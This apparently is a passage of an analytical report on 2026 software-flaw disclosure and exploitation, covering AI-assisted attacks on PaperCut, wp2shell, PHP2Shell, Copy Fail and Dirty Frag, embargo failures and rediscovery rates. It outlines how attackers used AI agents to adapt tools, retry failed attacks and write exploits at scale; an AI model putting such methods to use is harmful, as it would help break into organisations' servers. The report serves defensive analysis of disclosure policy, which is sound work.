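An earlier PaperCut flaw, fixed on 8 March 2023, also let outsiders run commands on the server without logging in. Attacks began in mid-April, about five weeks after the fix. Affiliates of the CL0P and LockBit ransomware gangs used the flaw, and in May CISA and the FBI warned that another gang, Bl00dy, had broken into schools through PaperCut, stolen data and encrypted files.

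In both 2023 and 2026, attackers used a public flaw against organisations that had not yet installed the fix, and schools suffered because many of them run PaperCut. The 2023 attacks involved several groups over several weeks, while one attacker in 2026 reached hundreds of organisations in two days. The known harm was still worse in 2023, when victims lost data and received ransom demands. Published accounts of the 2026 campaign go no further than stolen passwords and open connections.

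The 2026 campaign was new because the PaperCut agents adjusted their tools to different networks and went back to attempts that had failed, work that had previously required people. The Slammer worm was far faster, but it did the same thing to every machine. The cPanel attackers controlled about 100 times as many servers as the PaperCut attacker did. Blackpoint considers the saving of human effort the most important effect of AI in the PaperCut campaign, since the techniques themselves were familiar.

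The case also gives only limited support to the idea that shorter windows push attackers toward mass exploitation. The attacker had no secret to protect, because the flaws were public and others were already exploiting them. More servers were being repaired every day, which was a reason to act soon, and adding victims took little extra effort. Those incentives would have been much the same in 2023. The main change was that one attacker could act on them without a team.

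### A zero-day meant for a mass attack

A case from earlier in 2026 fits the argument better, because the attackers did have a secret flaw. On 11 May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that criminal groups had planned together to exploit a zero-day on a mass scale. The flaw was in a popular free tool for administering computers through a web browser, and it let an intruder skip the second step of a two-step login. Google reported it to the vendor and believes this may have stopped the attack.

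Google has "high confidence" that an AI model helped to find the flaw and build the exploit, though it does not think the model was its own Gemini. The code contained teaching-style comments, an invented severity score and textbook-like formatting. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the code but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the script. Google also argues that the flaw was a mistake in the program's logic, a built-in assumption about whom to trust. Language models are better at noticing this kind of mistake than older automated tools, which mostly look for crashes and unsafe handling of input.

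These criminals planned to hit many victims at once, unlike most of the zero-day attackers that Bilge and Dumitras studied. The argument about shorter windows predicts this, but Google does not report why they chose this approach. The risk that someone else would find the flaw may have influenced them. It may also have mattered that the flaw was useless without a valid password, since an attacker who holds passwords stolen from many organisations has a reason to try them all.

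### How common such attacks are

Google's November announcement about AI frameworks that exploit already-fixed flaws without human input also placed the threat at "Stage 5", Mancini (2026) reported for The Hill. At Stage 5, AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. The two claims are compatible if AI works without human input only from studying a fix to building an attack. The PaperCut case would fit that description well. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat team, said the attacks used unfixed flaws with greater speed and scale and did not depend on "groundbreaking methods". The announcement also promoted Google's own AI defence products.

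Other published cases are smaller. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied an operator whose agent independently searched for flaws, downloaded public exploits and tried them on targets. This agent also ran mainly on a DeepSeek model. CyberInsider, reporting on Google's September findings, describes an intrusion in which agents scanned for flaws, collected passwords and corrected their own errors. Here too, Google's researchers considered the agents' speed and independence new, but not their techniques.

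Attackers can also use agents against a few chosen targets. In its May report, Google described a group with suspected links to China that used agent tools against just two organisations, a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity company. Anthropic announced in November 2025 that AI had done 80 to 90% of the work in an espionage campaign, and called it the first large-scale case without substantial human intervention. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* quotes a critic who accepted that such tools probably cut labour costs but did not think they changed the rules. Lower labour costs are useful to spies with a few targets as well as to criminals with hundreds.

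None of these sources estimates the share of break-ins that involve AI agents, and Lbath and colleagues found no such figure in their review. Anthropic reported banning 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but this is a count of accounts rather than break-ins. It also covers only Anthropic's own customers, so it would not include the PaperCut attacker's use of a DeepSeek model.

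The known cases are also a poor sample. Researchers could reconstruct the PaperCut campaign in detail because the attacker carelessly left the files open, and a more careful attacker may leave no evidence of using agents. That would make AI-run attacks more common than the published cases suggest. But security firms have a commercial reason to publicise attacks that involve AI, which can make a few cases look like a general trend.

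The usual statistics would not settle the question even if every break-in were reported. The two PaperCut flaws received their CVE numbers on 28 August, according to Rapid7's *PaperCut NG/MF Critical Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild* (2026), and CISA added them to its list on 31 August (Beazley Security, 2026). That three-day interval is within the usual range since 2022. CISA listed the flaws because of the earlier attacks, on the same day that the AI campaign's author was setting up an empty workspace, so the entry would look the same if the 440 later break-ins had never happened.

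## wp2shell and PHP2Shell, 2026: a fix that gave the flaw away and a report that leaked

The PaperCut attacker began work four days after the first fix. Six weeks earlier, in July 2026, other attackers had begun attacking real sites about 90 minutes after a fix for WordPress came out. In October, news of two flaws in PHP, the programming language that WordPress and most other websites run on, spread a day before its developers had a fix ready. Researchers named the WordPress case wp2shell and the PHP case PHP2Shell. In both, the finders used AI and reported the flaws privately, and the flaws stayed secret for nearly the whole embargo.

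### wp2shell: one evening in July

wp2shell was a pair of flaws in WordPress itself, rather than in an add-on, that together let an outsider take over a site without a password. Adam Kues of the security firm Searchlight Cyber found them in July with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model. According to Searchlight Cyber's *wp2shell* (2026), the search took about ten hours and $25 of computing. That price leaves out Kues's own skill. Kues chose where to look, steered the model and checked its results, and thinks AI still handles such choices "quite poorly".

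WordPress released the fix on Friday 17 July, so the embargo lasted 16 days at most. WordPress developers work in public, and they had added the fix to the source code about an hour and a half earlier. In *Ninety minutes*, written for the security firm Patchstack, Jong (2026) calls that step "effectively the disclosure", since anyone watching could compare the old code with the new. In 2019, Project Zero said much the same about public fixes.

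Patchstack blocked the first attacks about 90 minutes after the release. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) gives clock times from the company's firewall for WordPress sites, and ELLIO's *wp2shell in the Wild* (2026) describes the traffic that reached a network of decoy servers. The table combines their records with Searchlight's.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| First half of July | Kues finds the flaws |
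| By 15 July | Searchlight warns its own customers and tells them how to protect themselves |
| 17 July | WordPress publishes the fix in its source code and releases it about 90 minutes later |
| About 90 minutes after the release | Patchstack blocks the first attacks |
| 17 July, 23:29 | Wordfence records the first probe, and 13 minutes later the first clear attack |
| 18 July, 08:12 | The first probe reaches ELLIO's decoys |
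| 18–19 July | Exploits written by other people begin to circulate |
| 19 July, 00:00 | The mass attack on ELLIO's decoys begins |
| 20 July | Searchlight publishes the full technical details |
| 21 July | CISA adds both flaws to its list |

### Three sensors, three starting times

The firms' starting times differ mostly because they watch different machines. Patchstack's software runs inside customers' websites and applies its rule only to sites still running the vulnerable version. Each of the more than 65,000 attempts it blocked had therefore passed any firewall in front of the site and targeted a site the attack could have harmed. Wordfence separates probes, which test whether the weak spot responds, from attacks on the flaw behind it. Patchstack reports an interval and Wordfence a time of day, so the activity they saw may have started at nearly the same time.

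ELLIO's decoys recorded their first probe almost nine hours after Wordfence recorded its first. A decoy looks like a website, but nobody visits it and no list of popular sites includes it. Attackers who had lists of WordPress sites probably went to those first, and reached the decoys only when they began to scan the wider internet. Decoys are a better guide to when an attack becomes indiscriminate, which here was on the second night.

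None of the three counts measures break-ins. ELLIO recorded more than 11,500 sessions from 241 addresses over four days. In about three quarters of them, the visitor only looked for the flaw or checked that it worked. In fewer than 1%, the visitor tried to get login details or control of the site. Patchstack found a similar pattern and traced the complete takeover attempts to three addresses, while ELLIO traced those on its decoys to three others. The number of sources suggests that many unconnected people acted at the same time, as they did after the exploit for the cPanel flaw came out.

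ELLIO's decoys had received no requests to the vulnerable endpoint in the ten days up to and including the release. That is fair evidence that nobody was exploiting the flaw widely before the fix, though a careful attacker with a few chosen targets would not have touched a decoy.

CISA's listing came four days after the release. That interval has been ordinary since 2022, so a data series built on CISA's list would not show that the attacks began within hours.

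### Forced updates and an unknown number of victims

WordPress pushed the fix to affected sites without waiting for their owners to install it. Few vendors can do this, and it directly shortens the patch gap. Searchlight says the updates reached a significant proportion of sites but left millions vulnerable. It does not explain how it arrived at that number.

Searchlight also says that hundreds of millions of websites were affected. That is probably too high for the full attack, because only the two newest release lines, 6.9 and 7.0, contained both flaws. Line 6.8 contained one of them, and older versions contained neither. Owners who had kept their sites up to date were therefore most at risk, just as careful people who had bought security software were when the Witty worm struck in 2004.

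Nobody has published a reliable count of the sites that attackers took over. UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026), from a University of Texas centre that helps public bodies with security, collects the available evidence. The security firm watchTowr counted more than 100 administrator accounts intruders had created on its decoys. MS-ISAC, which shares warnings among American state and local governments, saw both scanning and exploitation against its members. This evidence shows that the attacks worked, but it can't be used to estimate the total number of sites taken over.

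Forced updates give attackers a reason to hurry but leave them less to gain, as did the automatic updates that helped reduce worms. The wp2shell attacks were broad and fast, as the argument about shorter windows predicts. But freely available exploits and easy scanning would have caused a rush anyway, and the records don't show how much the shorter window contributed.

### Warning paying customers first

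Searchlight told its customers about wp2shell more than two days before the public advisory. In the firm's account, its head of content and communications presents this as a reason to buy its service, writing that customers had already begun to protect themselves while everyone else was "running the same race as attackers".

There is a reasonable case for the practice. An organisation that cannot install an update within 90 minutes is safe only if it prepares beforehand, and Searchlight's customers had time to do so. The income from these customers also pays for the search. Searchlight points out that exploit brokers would have paid many times what the search cost, and a finder who reports a flaw to the vendor gives up that money. The early notice did no visible harm, since ELLIO's decoys were quiet until the fix came out.

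But each customer who receives a warning is one more person who can leak it. The protective measures are also a risk, because they have to identify what to block, and anyone who sees them can tell which part of the program to examine. If searching the whole program costs $25, searching one part costs less. The decoys stayed quiet in July, so this did not happen on a large scale then, but the practice could still be unsafe.

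The other objection is about fairness. Searchlight's customers pay for advance protection and probably have security staff, while a charity with a WordPress site has neither and heard about the flaw at the same time as the attackers. A firm that sells early warnings also gains from any delay between discovery and fix, although nothing suggests that Searchlight slowed WordPress down.

Wordfence sells a similar advantage after the fix. Its paying customers received a firewall rule on 17 July, and users of its free version were to get the same rule on 16 August, four weeks after the mass attack. Free users could still install the fix, so the delay only deprived them of a second layer of defence.

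An episode from the same week suggests a better use of selective notice. Patchstack found that nearly all the firewall rules security companies had rushed out, including its own, had the same gap. It told the affected companies and the WordPress security team, which passed the warning to the large web hosts and firewall providers. Patchstack published only once they were updating their rules. A host that gets a warning can protect all its customers, including those who have never heard of the flaw. Even so, the head start was short, as attackers were using the gap by about 17:00 UTC on 21 July, the day before Patchstack's article appeared.

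### PHP2Shell: a problem that waited two years

PHP runs about 70% of the websites whose server language is known. The two PHP2Shell flaws were mistakes in how PHP manages memory and handles errors, so a site could be vulnerable even if its own code had no mistakes. Under the right conditions, the flaws let an outsider run commands on a server without logging in.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) is an unusually frank account of what came before. In 2024, the French firm Quarkslab carried out the first outside security audit of PHP in years. A developer fixing a problem the audit had found noticed the first signs of the more serious flaw. The security team suspected it might be exploitable, but nobody could show how.

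The team worked out several possible repairs, but all had drawbacks. One might break existing websites, another might let attackers crash servers, and a third would have required changes to many add-ons that other people maintained. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on a repair, so the work stopped and restarted for months. The Foundation, a non-profit body that pays some of PHP's developers, calls the delay "a structural failure".

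Disclosure deadlines are meant to end this kind of hesitation, but none applied. A developer on the project had found the flaw, so no outside finder could threaten to publish it.

Outsiders began reporting the flaw in August 2026. The security firm Calif had started an audit on 30 July as part of Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to the company's restricted security models. On 11 August, Calif reported a working attack and OpenAI separately reported the same underlying mistake. The security firm Wiz reported another way to exploit it on 24 August, and OpenAI reported more on 18 September. The repair was the Foundation's top security priority from 11 August, and developers eventually worked on it around the clock.

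Three outside teams found the same flaw within 13 days. Rediscovery was much rarer in RAND's collection, but the comparison is loose, because these teams were all examining PHP at the same time and two of them belonged to the same programme. Still, an attacker can point similar tools at the same famous software, and PHP2Shell is a clear example of rediscovery at a speed that the 90-day custom was not designed for.

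The audits also created other work for PHP's security team. Between 1 July and mid-October, it published 15 CVE records and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce.

### The last four days of the embargo

The developers planned to release the fix on 22 October, 72 days after Calif's report. The plan came apart in several places.

| Date (UTC) | Event |
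|---|---|
| 17 October | Security sensors record the first attempts to use the flaws |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' CVE numbers begin to circulate online |
| 20 October | watchTowr confirms the flaws; PHP moves the release to the next day |
| 20–21 October | Calif's video of a working attack circulates |
| 21 October, early | Chainguard publishes software containing the fix |
| 21 October, about 14:00 | PHP releases the fix |

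The leak started with a post on the forum Hacker News. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the post gave the two CVE numbers and the range of affected versions, and put the severity at 10 out of 10, while PHP's own rating was 9.2. The user later said they had not known about the embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. Attackers could learn from the post that serious flaws existed and roughly when a fix would appear, but not how to exploit them.

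watchTowr then confirmed the story in public. Its statement, quoted in Threat Landscape's *PHP Core RCEs CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619 Leak Early* (2026), began "We were all supposed to wait until Thursday". That removed any doubt for defenders, who could start to prepare, and for attackers as well.

The other two breaches revealed more. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports the Foundation's complaint that Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit running against several targets. Calif deleted the video, but copies spread, and the Foundation thinks they sped up other people's attempts to write exploits. The Foundation found no working exploit among those that circulated that evening.

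The Foundation also accuses Chainguard, which supplies ready-made software packages, of breaking the embargo on purpose. Like other distributors, Chainguard had received the fix in advance so that its users could update as soon as the flaws became public. It released its packages early on 21 October, which let attackers study the fix while everyone else was still waiting for it. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's request for comment.

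Advance notice to distributors has the same purpose as the notice Patchstack arranged for web hosts, and embargoes among Linux distributors also depend on it. Its weakness is that any one recipient can end the secrecy for all of them. Chainguard's customers gained a few hours this way, to the detriment of other PHP users.

The attempts of 17 October are harder to explain. Arghire (2026) gives the date in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (Syed and Khan, 2026) says that Amazon's cloud business also reported attempts before the public disclosure, but was not sure they would have worked on real systems. The 17 October attempts came three days before the forum post, so its author cannot have been the source. Somebody may have leaked the details privately or found the flaws independently, or researchers may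 have been testing their own work. Syed and Khan warn that the record gives no grounds for assuming the attackers used AI.

### Switching websites off

PHP could not release the fix at once because the developers were still packaging it. They announced the new release time a day ahead and gave no details of the flaws. *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (Redmond, 2026) quotes them as saying they might release the fix earlier if the details came out or attacks began.

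Site owners therefore knew for most of a day that the flaws were critical, but had no fix and no description of what to block. CERT-EU, the security team of the European Union's institutions, told organisations that could not install the fix at once to consider isolating their public sites until they could. Companies and governments took hundreds of sites offline, by Greig's count, and *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled* (Krazit, 2026) describes many that were taken down before the release, as a precaution. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites, according to *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026).

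Switching a site off closes the exploitation window on that machine, but the loss is certain and immediate. Whether switching off was sensible depended on how likely an attack was that day, and site owners had little information beyond a severity rating and a video of the exploit working.

Two days later, the freelance developer Luitjes (2026) complained in *I want my Wednesday back* that security vendors had told people to update within 15 minutes or face disaster. Luitjes agreed that the flaws were critical but objected to the panic. Sanabria, who follows security news on Substack, took a kinder view and hoped the publicity had at least won administrators the support they needed to install the fix.

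Deniz (2026), in *php2shell*, describes securing more than 300 websites in 24 hours, mostly thanks to an existing inventory of the PHP version on each server and tools that could update the servers automatically.

### Why the mass attack did not come

In late October, there was still little evidence of actual break-ins. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by 26 October attacks had succeeded only against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys. Sanabria knew of no breaches at about the same time. Arghire reports "mass activity" soon after the release, but the phrase refers to attempts reaching sensors. Luitjes cited a decoy network that had not yet recorded any attempt that could have worked.

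The main reason seems to be the flaws themselves. The attack depended on details of each server that an outsider usually cannot see, so one program could not simply run against every site. Luitjes estimated that an attacker would have to keep trying for days against a typical busy site, and that the owner would notice. Luitjes acknowledged not being an exploit specialist, but Sanabria also judged the flaws very hard to exploit and found that the public exploits did not work. Calif and the security firm Trail of Bits apparently had working exploits and kept them private.

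Deniz reports that a researcher soon overcame the difficulty, taking about 19 hours to break into an unpatched server that held $2,000 in Bitcoin as a prize, and then published the exploit. A contestant also got past the filters of Cloudflare, the internet company, in a public contest it had set up to test them. Breaking into one server in 19 hours does not show that attackers could break into thousands of sites in a weekend, but exploits tend to improve.

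Many servers will still be vulnerable if that happens. PHP released full updates only for version 8.2 and later. It also published minimal corrections for three older versions, but somebody has to build and install these by hand. Greig cites an analysis by the malware-scanning service VirusTotal that found PHP at 5.1 million internet addresses, at least 758,000 of them with versions that no longer receive updates. Greig also cites an estimate by Cisco's Talos research group that about half of vulnerable systems may never get the fix.

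The October fix was also incomplete. A related flaw became public two days later, and Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* that PHP planned no emergency release. The developers advised administrators to switch off the affected feature until the next regular update, which came on 19 November. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that PHP repaired seven critical flaws that day, one of them left over from the incomplete PHP2Shell fix. For nearly four weeks, attackers had known of a serious flaw that had no released fix. In early December, Irei was still asking whether October had been a real emergency or an overreaction.

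If attempts count as exploitation, the time-to-exploit, measured from the fix, was −4 days for PHP2Shell and about 90 minutes for wp2shell. PHP2Shell was the worse case by that measure, although only wp2shell led to a mass attack.

### Whether a different embargo would have helped

The length of the embargo hardly mattered for wp2shell, because the flaw stayed secret until the developers published the fix, which the attackers then worked from. If WordPress had waited another 74 days, to reach the usual 90, the same race would have started at the end of September, and somebody else might have found the flaw in the meantime, since such searches are so cheap. A longer wait would have helped only if WordPress had used it to prepare hosts and firewall providers.

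Withholding the details after the fix gave owners little extra time. Searchlight delayed its full write-up so that they could update over the weekend, but published it after three days, on 20 July, because other people's exploits were already public. Project Zero added a 30-day delay for the same purpose in 2021, but now holds that a fix gives users no grace period.

PHP2Shell is a harder case because a 30-day deadline would have expired on 10 September, while researchers were still finding new ways to exploit the mistake. The developers needed 71 days to produce a fix, and it was still incomplete. Enforcing the deadline would probably have meant publishing a critical flaw without a fix or releasing a worse fix. The usual 90 days, which ran until 9 November, would have been enough, but the extra time would also have created more opportunities for a leak. The trouble came at the end, when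 many people had to know about the fix to distribute it.

The embargo could have been shorter if the work had been done earlier. The Foundation says that its security team is moving to majority decisions and that a fix stuck on hard trade-offs would now reach its leadership much sooner. If this had happened in 2024, there might have been no emergency in 2026.

Another difference is that WordPress could install its fix on other people's sites, whereas PHP relied on distributors, hosts and individual administrators. The difficulty of the exploit protected PHP's users more than any step of coordinated disclosure did.

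### A proposal for flaws that AI finds

Syed and Khan use PHP2Shell to illustrate FedTrust-CVDv2, their system for handling such reports. They observe that AI can produce plausible findings faster than maintainers can check them, so they propose treating each step of disclosure as a separate action with its own requirements. A private report to the vendor needs credible evidence and a responsible human reviewer, even if much is still uncertain. A public advisory needs a reviewed text and several named people to sign it. Whoever is on call can authorize an urgent warning with few details.

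Every approval applies to one version of the evidence, one text and one audience, and it expires. If a finder adds a recipient or changes the advisory, the approval lapses and somebody has to grant it again. The software allows an action only if seven conditions all hold:

Permit = I ∧ E ∧ V ∧ H ∧ B ∧ F ∧ C

The symbol ∧ means "and". The conditions are that the participants are entitled to act (I), the evidence is current and within scope (E), independent checks support it (V), a human has approved (H), the request matches exactly what that person approved (B), nobody has withdrawn the permission since (F), and the necessary institutions have done what is required of them (C). An AI system may summarise evidence or suggest recipients, but it may not sign as a human, change an embargo or publish a CVE record.

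The strictest independent check requires a second organisation to see the problem on the vulnerable version and confirm that it is absent from both a comparable harmless set-up and the fixed version. Two AI agents run by one company do not count as independent. Such checks could help a team like PHP's, which had to work through more than 100 useless reports. They would help less with an incomplete fix, because the fixed version can pass every test the checkers think of.

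Syed and Khan tested the system on 675 invented cases, 25 of them valid and 650 with a deliberate fault. It accepted all the valid cases and rejected all the faulty ones. When they removed one safeguard at a time, between 25 and 75 faulty cases got through. They had written both the rules and the faults, so the test shows only that the software follows its rules. The test involved no real flaws, vendors or AI models, and they accept that it does not show whether the system would speed up disclosure or reduce attacks.

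They do not claim it would have prevented the October attempts, and they acknowledge that a recipient can leak what it has legitimately received. Under their rules, Chainguard's release would have counted as an action without approval, but a company that already holds the fix, or a forum user who has heard a rumour, can publish without going through the software. A signed record would make it easier to establish afterwards who knew what and when, which might make recipients more careful. It would also add reviews and signatures to a process that, in the WordPress case, had 90 minutes to spare.

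## Copy Fail and Dirty Frag, 2026: the Linux embargo that broke and the case for fixing in the open

PHP's developers prepared their fix in private. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, usually cannot do this because they review one another's changes on public mailing lists. Two serious kernel flaws, Copy Fail and Dirty Frag, became public eight days apart in spring 2026. In both cases, anyone could read a fix before the organisations that deliver it to users knew it was urgent.

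An attacker who already has limited access to a machine, through a hosting account or a break-in at one website, can use either flaw to take full control, but cannot use either one to get in from outside.

The kernel security team gets such flaws fixed, and distributors such as Red Hat, Ubuntu and Debian then build the fix into their own versions of Linux and send out updates. The distributors share a private mailing list, which accepts embargoes of at most 14 days and prefers fewer than seven, according to Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*. Anyone who finds a kernel flaw must tell the kernel team first, wait for the fix and then tell the distributors. *Documentation*, a 2023 proposal to amend the kernel's rules, gives one reason the two groups are hard to coordinate. The kernel team counts an embargo from when a fix exists, while the distributors count from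 the first message they receive.

### Copy Fail: 168 scores on a Saturday

A researcher at the security firm Theori picked out a promising part of the kernel's encryption code, and Xint, the firm's AI tool for testing software, then found Copy Fail. The AI scan took an hour, according to The Decoder. CyberScoop reports that Theori told the kernel security team on 23 March. On 29 April, 37 days later, the firm published the flaw along with a working exploit. Copy Fail affects mainstream kernels built since 2017.

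CyberScoop also makes the doubtful claim that the major distributors had issued fixes before that date. Theori's announcement described emergency updates that vendors were still sending out. A week later, a commenter on flipped's *Dirtyfrag*, a Hacker News thread, complained that Amazon had released its fix only the day before.

Distributors complained that nobody had told them which of the many kernel fixes mattered. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the kernel, replied that his team had given Copy Fail a severity score, which it seldom does. Solar Designer (2026), the founder of the Openwall project, found in the records that the team had scored 168 flaws in one day, Saturday 25 April. Copy Fail got 7.8 out of 10 and the rest got between 7.1 and 9.8, so the scores gave distributors no reason to single out Copy Fail.

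Kroah-Hartman also wrote that nobody has to warn the kernel's CVE team before an exploit comes out. James (2026), a developer of the Gentoo distribution, pointed out that the kernel's security team knew how serious the flaw was. Brian Pak of Theori had said that the firm included a working exploit in its report and later learned that distributors do not automatically receive such details. A message on a public kernel list had mentioned the flaw's main effect as early as 27 March. James asked whether the kernel project was "honestly proud of how this went".

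Theori could have told the distributors itself, but others had already given up doing so. In March the security firm Qualys announced that it would coordinate kernel flaws only with the kernel team. Qualys acknowledged that the distributors had tested its fixes thoroughly and prepared updates in advance, but it found their policies and the kernel team's too different to satisfy both. Solar Designer did not blame researchers for this, and asked the kernel team to alert the distributors directly to the few flaws that matter most, about a week before publication and never more than 14 days before.

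CISA added Copy Fail to its list on 1 May, two days after publication, a typical gap. The Decoder reports that Iranian attackers were using the flaw within days to take over servers and flood other sites with traffic.

### Dirty Frag: an embargo of a few hours

According to *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (jefftk, 2026), the security researcher Hyunwoo Kim saw immediately that the fix for Copy Fail was not enough. Kim found two related flaws in the kernel's networking code, together known as Dirty Frag. One is in the code for IPsec, a method of encrypting network traffic, and the other is in the code for RxRPC, a protocol used by a distributed file system. The table combines Kim's timeline, which a commenter copied into the Hacker News thread, with the one in *Dirty Frag* by Laovakul and Pawanawiwat of the security firm Reconix.

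| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 April | Kim reports the RxRPC flaw privately to the kernel team, with an exploit, and posts a fix on a public list |
| 30 April | Kim does the same for the IPsec flaw; nine hours later Kuan-Ting Chen reports that flaw too |
| 4 May | Chen posts the version of the IPsec fix that the developers go on to adopt |
| 7 May | The developers add that fix to the public networking code |
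| 7 May | Kim tells the distributors, who agree to keep the flaws secret for five days |
| 7 May | Somebody else publishes an exploit for the IPsec flaw; Kim publishes everything |
| 8 May | The IPsec fix reaches the stable kernels; the RxRPC flaw has no released fix |

Kim and the distributors had agreed beforehand that Kim would publish if a third party did so first. Some commenters in the Hacker News thread objected that the agreement did not require publishing a working exploit. Others replied that attackers could easily have made their own, and that administrators needed the code to test their protective measures. Laovakul and Pawanawiwat side with Kim, preferring one reliable account to several partial ones.

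AlmaLinux had updated kernels on the day of the early publication, but Ubuntu, Red Hat, SUSE and Debian were still working on theirs. On 8 May Greg KH (2026) confirmed that no released kernel contained a fix for the RxRPC flaw. Administrators could switch off the affected parts of the kernel, but on some machines that would break encrypted connections between offices. The precaution many had taken against Copy Fail did not protect them from Dirty Frag.

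The Decoder reports that Microsoft's security team confirmed attacks within 24 hours. Its source is a blog post by Himanshu Anand, the critic of the 90-day custom, who describes the attacks as limited. The number of victims is unknown.

### Who published the exploit

Kim blamed "an unrelated third party", and The Record's *dirty frag linux kernel hit by second major bug* reported that nobody knew who it was. It was probably SiCk, who posted on the evening of 7 May to oss-security, a public mailing list about flaws in open-source software. *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* (SiCk, 2026) said that one of the exploits in circulation was SiCk's own work, based on the public fix. Brad Spengler, who develops security add-ons for Linux, had already pointed out publicly that the fix resembled Copy Fail. SiCk had not contacted anyone on the distributors' list, did not know that the embargo would end on 12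 May, and apologised to Kim.

Outsiders cannot verify SiCk's account, but the evidence favours it. The exploit covered only the IPsec flaw, whose fix had just gone into the public code, whereas Kim had sent the distributors details of both flaws. James accepted the account and thanked SiCk for correcting the record, adding that it showed how quickly people now turn fixes into exploits.

So nobody seems to have broken a promise. The Decoder attributes the leak to people who had independently discovered the same class of flaw, but SiCk started from the fix. Chen, who did rediscover the flaw independently, reported it privately and helped to repair it. Of the two, better secrecy would have stopped only SiCk.

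Laovakul and Pawanawiwat point out that the fixes and their descriptions had been on a public list for about a week before the distributors were told. Part of that delay came from the distributors' own rule that finders should wait for the fix before contacting them. If Kim had written to them on 30 April, a 14-day embargo would have lasted until 14 May, and they would have had a week to prepare before SiCk's exploit appeared. But they would have been working from a provisional fix, because Chen didn't post the final approach until 4 May.

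### How often two people find the same flaw

The case for keeping a flaw secret depends on others rarely finding it independently. In 2017, RAND estimated that they did so for only 0.87% of flaws within 90 days and 5.7% within a year.

Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris reached much higher figures in *Taking Stock* (2017). They examined more than 4,300 serious flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, an encryption library, and found that 15 to 20% were reported again by a second person within a year. For Android, the rate was 13.9% within 60 days, 20% within 90 days and a little over 21% within 120 days.

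The two studies' estimates differ by a factor of more than 20 at the 90-day mark if Android is the comparison, but they counted different things. RAND counted a rediscovery only if the flaw became public, and its flaws came from a small group of professionals, who may have been looking where few others did. Herr, Schneier and Morris studied popular products whose makers pay outsiders to report flaws. Many people search such products with similar tools, so several people report an easy flaw while nobody reports a difficult one. Their count also depends on how carefully each project recorded duplicates and, like RAND's, leaves out anyone who found a flaw and did not report it.

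RAND's collection is the closer match for a government deciding whether to keep a flaw secret for years. A flaw waiting for a vendor's fix is more like the ones in *Taking Stock*, because an outside researcher has usually just found it in widely used software. The Android figures, which date from years before AI agents joined the search, suggest that someone else would have found one in five flaws by the end of a full 90-day embargo. Most second finders in those records were honest, since they reported what they found, so one in five is not the chance of an attack.

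No comparable study covers the AI searches of 2026. People have instead told stories about individual flaws.

| Case | What happened |
|---|---|
| Anand's report to an online shop, April 2026 | Ten people had reported the flaw in the previous six weeks |
| Dirty Frag, the IPsec flaw, April 2026 | A second report arrived after nine hours |
| PHP2Shell, August 2026 | Three teams reported the same mistake within 13 days |

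Anand's case is the most quoted. The flaw let a customer complete an order without paying, and the company told Anand that he was the eleventh person to report it. Anand asks how many others found it and said nothing. He also quotes someone who sorts incoming reports and sees waves of near-identical ones within days of somebody finding a flaw with an AI tool.

These stories show that several people can now find the same flaw within a short time, but not how often this happens, because that would require counting the flaws that only one person found. If companies receive 1,000 reports in a month and 50 are followed by a second report of the same flaw within 90 days, the rediscovery rate is 5%. If ten of those 50 finders write blog posts about the coincidence, a reader sees ten rediscoveries in ten stories, and the same ten posts could appear if the rate were 50%.

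These cases are also unusual. Anand's flaw was serious, easy to exploit and six weeks old, so it had more time than most to attract reports. The PHP teams were all auditing the same program. Chen and Kim were both looking at kernel code a day after Copy Fail was published, which showed researchers where to look. On 13 May, other researchers published Fragnesia, another relative of Dirty Frag. In such cases one discovery prompts the next, and a second finder is much more likely soon after a famous flaw than for a flaw picked at random.

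Duplicate reports also undercount rediscoveries, because criminals and spies don't file them. A large vendor or a bounty platform could settle much of this by publishing, for every report in a given period, whether a second one came within 30, 60 or 90 days and whether the fix was already public by then.

### The case against embargoes

Jeremy Stanley coordinates the handling of reported flaws for several large open-source projects, which were receiving a flood of reports from people using large language models (LLMs). On 28 April, the day before Copy Fail was published, he asked the oss-security list whether to keep embargoing flaws found by LLMs (Stanley, 2026, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*). He was tempted to stop, on the assumption that anyone could easily find the same flaws.

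Stanley worried about rediscovery, in which someone else independently finds the same flaw. He also worried that the companies running AI services train their models on what users type, so a maintainer who asks a chatbot to help with a secret fix might be adding the flaw to its training data. He suggested that maintainers not use AI for work under embargo.

In a second message the next day, Stanley gave practical reasons for going public. His projects allow at most 90 days of secrecy, and handling so many reports privately was causing accidents that broke embargoes. Overloaded developers were already using public AI services on secret reports, and some resisted being told to stop. If the reports were public from the start, many more people could help fix the flaws.

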